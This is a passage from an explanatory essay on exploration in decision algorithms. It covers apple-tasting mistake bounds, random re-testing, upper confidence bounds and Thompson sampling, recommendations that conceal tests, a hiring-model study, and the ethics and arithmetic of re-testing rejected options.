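These are worst cases, and a luckier sequence of apples could lead to far fewer mistakes. The limit also grows more slowly than the number of apples. For a million apples it is about 4,477, only about ten times the limit for 10,000 apples, and she can re-test a smaller share of her rejects.

### When one-sided feedback matters most

Raman and colleagues proved that, as the number of apples *T* grows, the unavoidable number of mistakes either stays below a fixed limit, grows like √*T*, or grows like *T*. Which of these happens depends on the patterns the sorter thinks possible.

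Suppose there is no limit to the number of apple varieties, and a taster knows that exactly one is rotten. She can taste everything until she meets the rotten variety, and will make only one mistake. Now suppose that exactly one variety is good. With full feedback, she could throw everything away until she learned that she had discarded a good apple, again making only one mistake. But with one-sided feedback, she learns whether an apple is good only by tasting it. If 10,000 apples arrive as 100 varieties of 100 apples each, she may eat 99 rotten apples if she tastes one of each variety, or throw away 100 good ones if she skips a variety. Either way, she risks about 100 mistakes, the square root of the number of apples.

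For this case, Raman and colleagues give a simple rule, which is to taste an apple from any variety she has already skipped 100 times. The rule makes at most 201 mistakes and needs no random draws. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, later proved that re-testing without randomness works in general, though with a somewhat higher limit on mistakes. An institution that would rather not re-test at random could therefore follow a fixed rule.

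Mistakes grow in proportion to *T* only when the possible patterns are too varied to learn even with full feedback. One-sided feedback therefore never makes a learnable pattern unlearnable, but it can increase mistakes from a handful to hundreds. If the feedback is also noisy, so that no rule is always right, the number of mistakes beyond the best rule's still grows roughly like √*T*.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the sorter sees all the apples at the start and chooses their order, much as a company with a pile of applications decides whom to interview next. This adds a fourth possible growth rate, in which mistakes grow at most logarithmically with the number of apples. Choosing the order doesn't help much when only one of many varieties is good, because she still has to taste the others to find it.

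*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) adds a charge for every change of option. A hospital that returns to an abandoned drug, for example, may have to retrain its staff. In the paper's version of apple tasting, one option shows how both would have done and the other shows nothing. In each of *T* rounds, a learner using the uninformative option starts a trial of the other with probability of about 1/√*T*, and she continues the trial for as long as the option being tried has done better since it began. Her regret (how much worse she does than if she had always used the better option) still grows only like √*T*, even counting the charges. But if each option shows only its own result, as in an ordinary bandit problem, switching charges can raise the growth to about *T*<sup>2/3</sup>. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the regret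 would be 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

### Three ways back to a rejected repair

The apple taster re-tests at a constant rate, but exploration algorithms can also use the evidence so far. Suppose the standard repair for a fault has worked 60 times out of 100, and a new one has failed both times anyone tried it. An adviser following the greedy rule will recommend the standard repair to every customer from then on, even if the new one would work 80% of the time.

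With random re-testing, the adviser picks a repair at random for a share of customers. If that share is 10%, 5% of all customers get the new repair, so the adviser returns to it after about 20 customers on average. This is easy to run and explain. But if the new repair is useless, one customer in 20 still gets it unless the adviser reduces the share over time. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives a standard schedule that would set the share at 10% for the thousandth customer and 1% for the millionth.

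Another approach is to give uncertain options the benefit of the doubt. The adviser scores each repair by its upper confidence bound, a high but still plausible estimate of its success rate, and recommends the one with the highest score. In the version that Slivkins describes, the score is

$$\text{average so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of tries and *T* is the total number of customers. With 1,000 customers, the standard repair scores 0.60 + 0.37 = 0.97 and the new one scores 0 + 2.63, so the next customer gets the new repair. If it keeps failing, its score falls below the standard repair's after 13 more tries. If it works 80% of the time, its score will probably stay higher.

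Thirteen further failures are a lot for the customers who get them. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, warn that methods based on upper confidence bounds can be too conservative in practice and may do well only over very long periods. In their simulations of apple tasting, they got better results with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that recommends each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence. To do this, the adviser randomly draws a plausible success rate for each repair and recommends the repair with the higher draw.

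If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the new repair has a 6.8% chance of being better despite its two failures, so about one customer in 15 gets it. The next table shows how each rule would respond to the result of one more try.

| Rule | Chance that the next customer gets the new repair | Chance after a third failure | Chance after a success instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 0% | no further try | no further try |
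| random re-testing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| upper confidence bound | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 6.8% | 2.8% | 18.6% |

Thompson sampling re-tests an option less often after a failure and more often after a success, so few customers get a repair that keeps failing. The re-test rate also depends on the starting assumption, and an adviser that began by assuming new repairs were unlikely to work would re-test this one less often.

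All three rules need records of how often people tried each option and what happened. Researchers have also adapted them to cases that differ from one another. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* describes two such methods, one based on confidence bounds, and tests them on systems that save money by using more than one language model.

### Getting people to follow an exploratory recommendation

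An adviser can recommend a doubtful option, but users decide whether to try it. Each user bears the risk of trying it, while most of the benefit goes to people who come later. She may therefore prefer to let others explore, as happens in groups that share all their results and still give up on a good option.

Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry showed in 2014 that an adviser can overcome this by controlling what users know. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example, which we restate here with two hiking trails. Trail A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trail B has a 40% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. Each trail has the same value for everybody, and each person walks only once.

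The first walker takes A, because it is worth 0.5 on average and B only 0.4. If the adviser published her result, the next walker would try B only if A was worth less than 0.4. So there is a 60% chance that nobody would ever try B.

Suppose the adviser withholds the result and recommends B to the second walker whenever A is worth less than 0.799. The walker knows this policy but not A's value. If the adviser recommends B, she can conclude only that A is worth between 0 and 0.799, or 0.3995 on average. B's 0.4 is slightly better, so she follows the advice. The chance that she tries B is now 80%.

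If A was worth at least 0.799, the second walker also took A, so the adviser sends the third walker to B. The adviser also sends her there if the second walker found B wonderful. She can't tell which reason applies, but when she gets this advice, B is worth 0.18 more to her than A on average, so she follows it. After three walkers, the adviser knows both trails and sends everyone else to the better one.

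These later walkers average 0.70, compared with 0.63 if the adviser had published every result from the start. The second and third walkers together get about 0.12 less than they would have with full publication, so the gains of two later walkers make up for the loss.

Slivkins describes a more general method that hides a few tests among many sincere recommendations. In the trail example, his condition guarantees that the second walker will follow the advice if the adviser uses her recommendation as a test with a probability of at most 2.6% and otherwise recommends the trail it believes is best for her. This condition is conservative, and Kremer, Mansour and Perry's scheme allows much more testing.

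### Consent and disclosure

When the adviser sends the third walker to B, there is a 39% chance that she is part of a test. In that case A is worth 0.90 on average, which the adviser already knows, and B only 0.40. If the adviser told her this, she would refuse. The scheme works because she agrees to a policy that is good for her on average without knowing when she is being tested.

These models do not require the adviser to lie about its policy. In *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024), the adviser announces its method in advance and has to stick to it. Users therefore know that some recommendations may be tests, but not which ones. This notice may be enough for films or hiking trails, but it seems inadequate for medicine, where a patient would want to know if her doctor has good evidence for a different treatment.

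The adviser could instead label each test and pay people to take part. Peter Frazier and colleagues studied this approach in 2014. The third walker would need to be paid at least 0.50 on average to cover her expected loss. This approach lets her give informed consent and moves the cost to the adviser, which may then run fewer tests. Volunteers may also differ from other users, so their results might not apply to everyone.

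Secrecy can also fail in practice because users talk to friends, read reviews and hear traffic reports. Chakarov and colleagues consider a case where each walker has a 50% chance of privately learning all the earlier results. Suppose A is worth 0.6. A walker who knows this won't try B, whatever the adviser recommends, and the adviser can't tell who knows. The adviser then can't solve the problem using only recommendations that everyone would follow. They show that more flexible messages can still solve it in this example, but that in some others no message works.

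The theory also assumes that users reason correctly about the adviser's policy and that the adviser wants what is best for them as a group. A company could use the same secrecy to promote a product on which it earns a commission and call the recommendation a test. Outsiders could check that claim only if the company kept a record of which recommendations were tests and what it learned from them.

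### A hiring model that rewards uncertainty

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used a Fortune 500 company's hiring records to compare two résumé-screening models. Both predicted whether an applicant would get and accept a job offer if the company interviewed her. One followed the greedy rule and chose the applicants with the best predictions. The other used upper confidence bounds, so when two applicants had equally good predictions, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher.

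| Who chooses the applicants to interview | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen who would be hired |
|---|---|---|
| the company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| greedy model | 4.2% | 32% |
| exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring model would yield about five fewer hires per hundred interviews than the greedy model, which is a rough measure of what a company gives up by exploring. Both models still did far better than the recruiters, and the exploring model gave many more interviews to groups about which the company had little evidence. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in how promising different applicants were, and found that exploring models learned about these changes more effectively.

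Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates from applicants the company had already interviewed, rather than from a live trial, and gave more weight to those who resembled the models' choices. The models could also learn only from applicants the recruiters had chosen, so they missed much of the evidence that exploration is supposed to provide. A hire shows that the company liked an applicant, not that she did the job well. But among the small group of workers with performance records, higher scores from either model appeared to go with better ratings and more promotions.

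The company had also, in effect, been interviewing some applicants at random. It assigned applications to screeners by chance, and some screeners were more lenient than others, so whether a borderline applicant got an interview depended partly on luck. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. Among borderline applicants, those the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This randomness makes the evidence stronger than the reweighted estimates, but we can learn little from it about applicants whom even lenient screeners rejected.

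A company could fill that gap by accepting a random sample of the options its adviser rejects. In the earlier comparison of two advisers, a random sample of 100 rejected options from each would contain about 20 good ones for adviser A and about 34 for the more cautious adviser B. The company could discover that B rejects too much without trying all 1,230 rejected options. For the same reason, participants in the trust experiment became less cynical when they learned about every stranger.

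### A film list with a few random choices

An adviser that recommends several options at once can explore with less disruption to users, because they can ignore the options they don't like. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* reports an experiment in which more than 600 people looked for a film to watch on an invented streaming service. The service recommended five films at a time and, depending on the group, replaced between none and all five with randomly chosen films.

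When a list included one or two random films, people did not rate the recommendations as significantly less relevant, helpful or transparent. When random films filled a large part of the list, ratings fell. People also clicked on far fewer recommendations, so the additional exploration produced less to learn from. The researchers chose the films at random to see how much harm exploration could do, and a better way of choosing them might do less harm.

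The experiment covered a single choice of film, so it can't show whether people would get tired of random suggestions over months. A random suggestion also produces evidence about a film's quality only if somebody watches it. Users choosing from a list of treatments or suppliers might pass over the doubtful option every time.

Some users may also tolerate less exploration than others. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) analyzed film ratings and music listening and found that users with short histories tended to stop benefiting from more varied recommendations sooner. One of its main measures was whether a recommendation list contained the item the user went on to choose. That measure counts an unfamiliar film as a failure even if the user would have loved it, so the analysis may exaggerate the harm from exploration. But it raises a fair concern that exploration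 could harm newcomers most, because they have had few good recommendations to make up for a bad one.

### Cheaper evidence and its biases

Before running any trials, an adviser's developers can look for existing evidence, such as results from people who ignored the advice. Suppose an adviser tells 1,000 gardeners that a certain shrub won't survive in their gardens. Fifty plant it anyway, mostly because they have a sheltered corner, and 40 of the shrubs survive. The adviser was wrong to reject the shrub for everyone, but the survival rate in the other 950 gardens wouldn't necessarily be 80%. People who ignore advice often have a good reason, which makes the rejected option look better than it would be for others. The bias can also go the other way, since a warning may make people judge the option more harshly when they try it.

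Appeals have different gaps. A rejected applicant can appeal only if she knows about the rejection, and she is more likely to do so if she has time and expects to win. Appeals also work only when the rejected option is a person, so they can't be used to re-test a drug. A successful appeal shows that a reviewer disagreed with the adviser, but the employer learns who was right only if it then hires the applicant. The reviewer may also defer to the adviser, as the Greek teachers tended to when the marks were harsh.

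Hospitals or companies that use a different adviser may already have tried the rejected option. Their results are most useful if the advisers were assigned at random. Otherwise, a treatment may look better at another hospital because that hospital has healthier patients or more experienced staff. If the two advisers tend to make the same mistakes, neither place will have results for the options that both reject.

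| Source of evidence | Cases it misses | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| people who ignored the advice | people who followed it | too favourable if they had good reasons, too harsh if the warning influenced their judgement |
| appeals | people who don't know about the rejection or don't contest it | towards people with strong cases or the means to fight |
| places with another adviser | options that both advisers reject | differences between the places |
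| lenient decision-makers | options that everyone rejects | little if chance assigns the cases |
| accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones | kinds that nobody accepts | wrong if people rejected cases for reasons missing from the records |

The last of these methods was reasonable for the hiring study because the recruiters saw largely the same résumés that the models received and did not meet the applicants before choosing. It would be riskier in a hospital, where a doctor may withhold a treatment because a patient looks frail, even though the frailty isn't in the record.

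None of these sources covers an option that everyone avoids, but they can help developers decide what to re-test. If 40 shrubs have survived when the adviser predicted they would die, a small trial in ordinary gardens is a better use of effort than trials of a hundred plants picked at random.

### Somebody has to eat the rotten apples

In the apple-tasting formula, eating a rotten apple is as bad as wasting a good one. If it were 25 times as bad, the same calculation would have the sorter re-test only about one reject in 224, a fifth as often as before. She would lose more good apples before correcting her rule, and her total loss, counted in wasted apples, could be five times as high. If one bad apple could kill her, she shouldn't re-test by tasting at all.

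An average benefit can also hide harm to individuals. If an adviser prescribed a doubtful drug to one patient in 45, the results could benefit thousands of later patients, but the drug might kill a patient who received it. The policy's average benefit would not justify her death to her family. This is the main objection to re-testing, and better algorithms can't remove it, because learning from trials requires somebody to go through them.

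The objection has less force when the trial is likely to benefit the person in it. A rejected applicant who gets an interview as a test gains a chance at a job, and most of the burden falls on the employer and on whoever would have had the interview instead. In the cancer example, continuing radiotherapy for some patients with fast-growing tumours would give them the treatment that was wrongly withheld because of the model. Refusing to test also hurts people who would have done well with a rejected option, but that doesn't entitle an adviser to endanger someone else without her consent.

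Where a failed trial does limited and reversible harm, the decision comes down to simple arithmetic. Re-testing is worthwhile if

$$p\,N g \;>\; (1-p)\,n\,\ell$$

where *p* is the chance that the rejected option is really better, *N* is the number of later occasions on which people would use it, and *g* is the gain each time. On the other side, *n* is the number of trials and *ℓ* is the loss from each if the option is worse. The formula assumes that the trials settle the question and that people act on the result.

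Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 10% chance that a rejected repair is better than her usual one. If it is, it will save an hour per job. To find out, she needs five trials, each wasting two hours if the repair is worse. The expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 hours and the expected gain is 0.1 hours per job, so the test is worthwhile only if she expects to do more than 90 such jobs.

The same formula covers cases where re-testing makes no sense. *p* is close to zero if plenty of evidence already shows that the option is worse, and *N* is close to zero if nobody will use the result. If a failure could kill someone, an unsupervised trial is unacceptable at any sensible value of *ℓ*. Developers should then look for safer evidence, such as laboratory tests or existing records, or leave the question to a clinical trial with informed consent and independent oversight. By contrast, an AI agent that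 once had a file converter fail can try it again at the start of every session, because a failed attempt takes a few seconds.

Many AI advisers serve a large number of people, which makes re-testing more worthwhile. If a hundred mechanics with 50 jobs each share an adviser, the expected gain from the same five trials is 500 hours, even though no mechanic has enough jobs to justify the test alone. The adviser's developers could tell one mechanic that the repair is a test, pay her for the 9 hours she can expect to lose, and share the result with the other 99.
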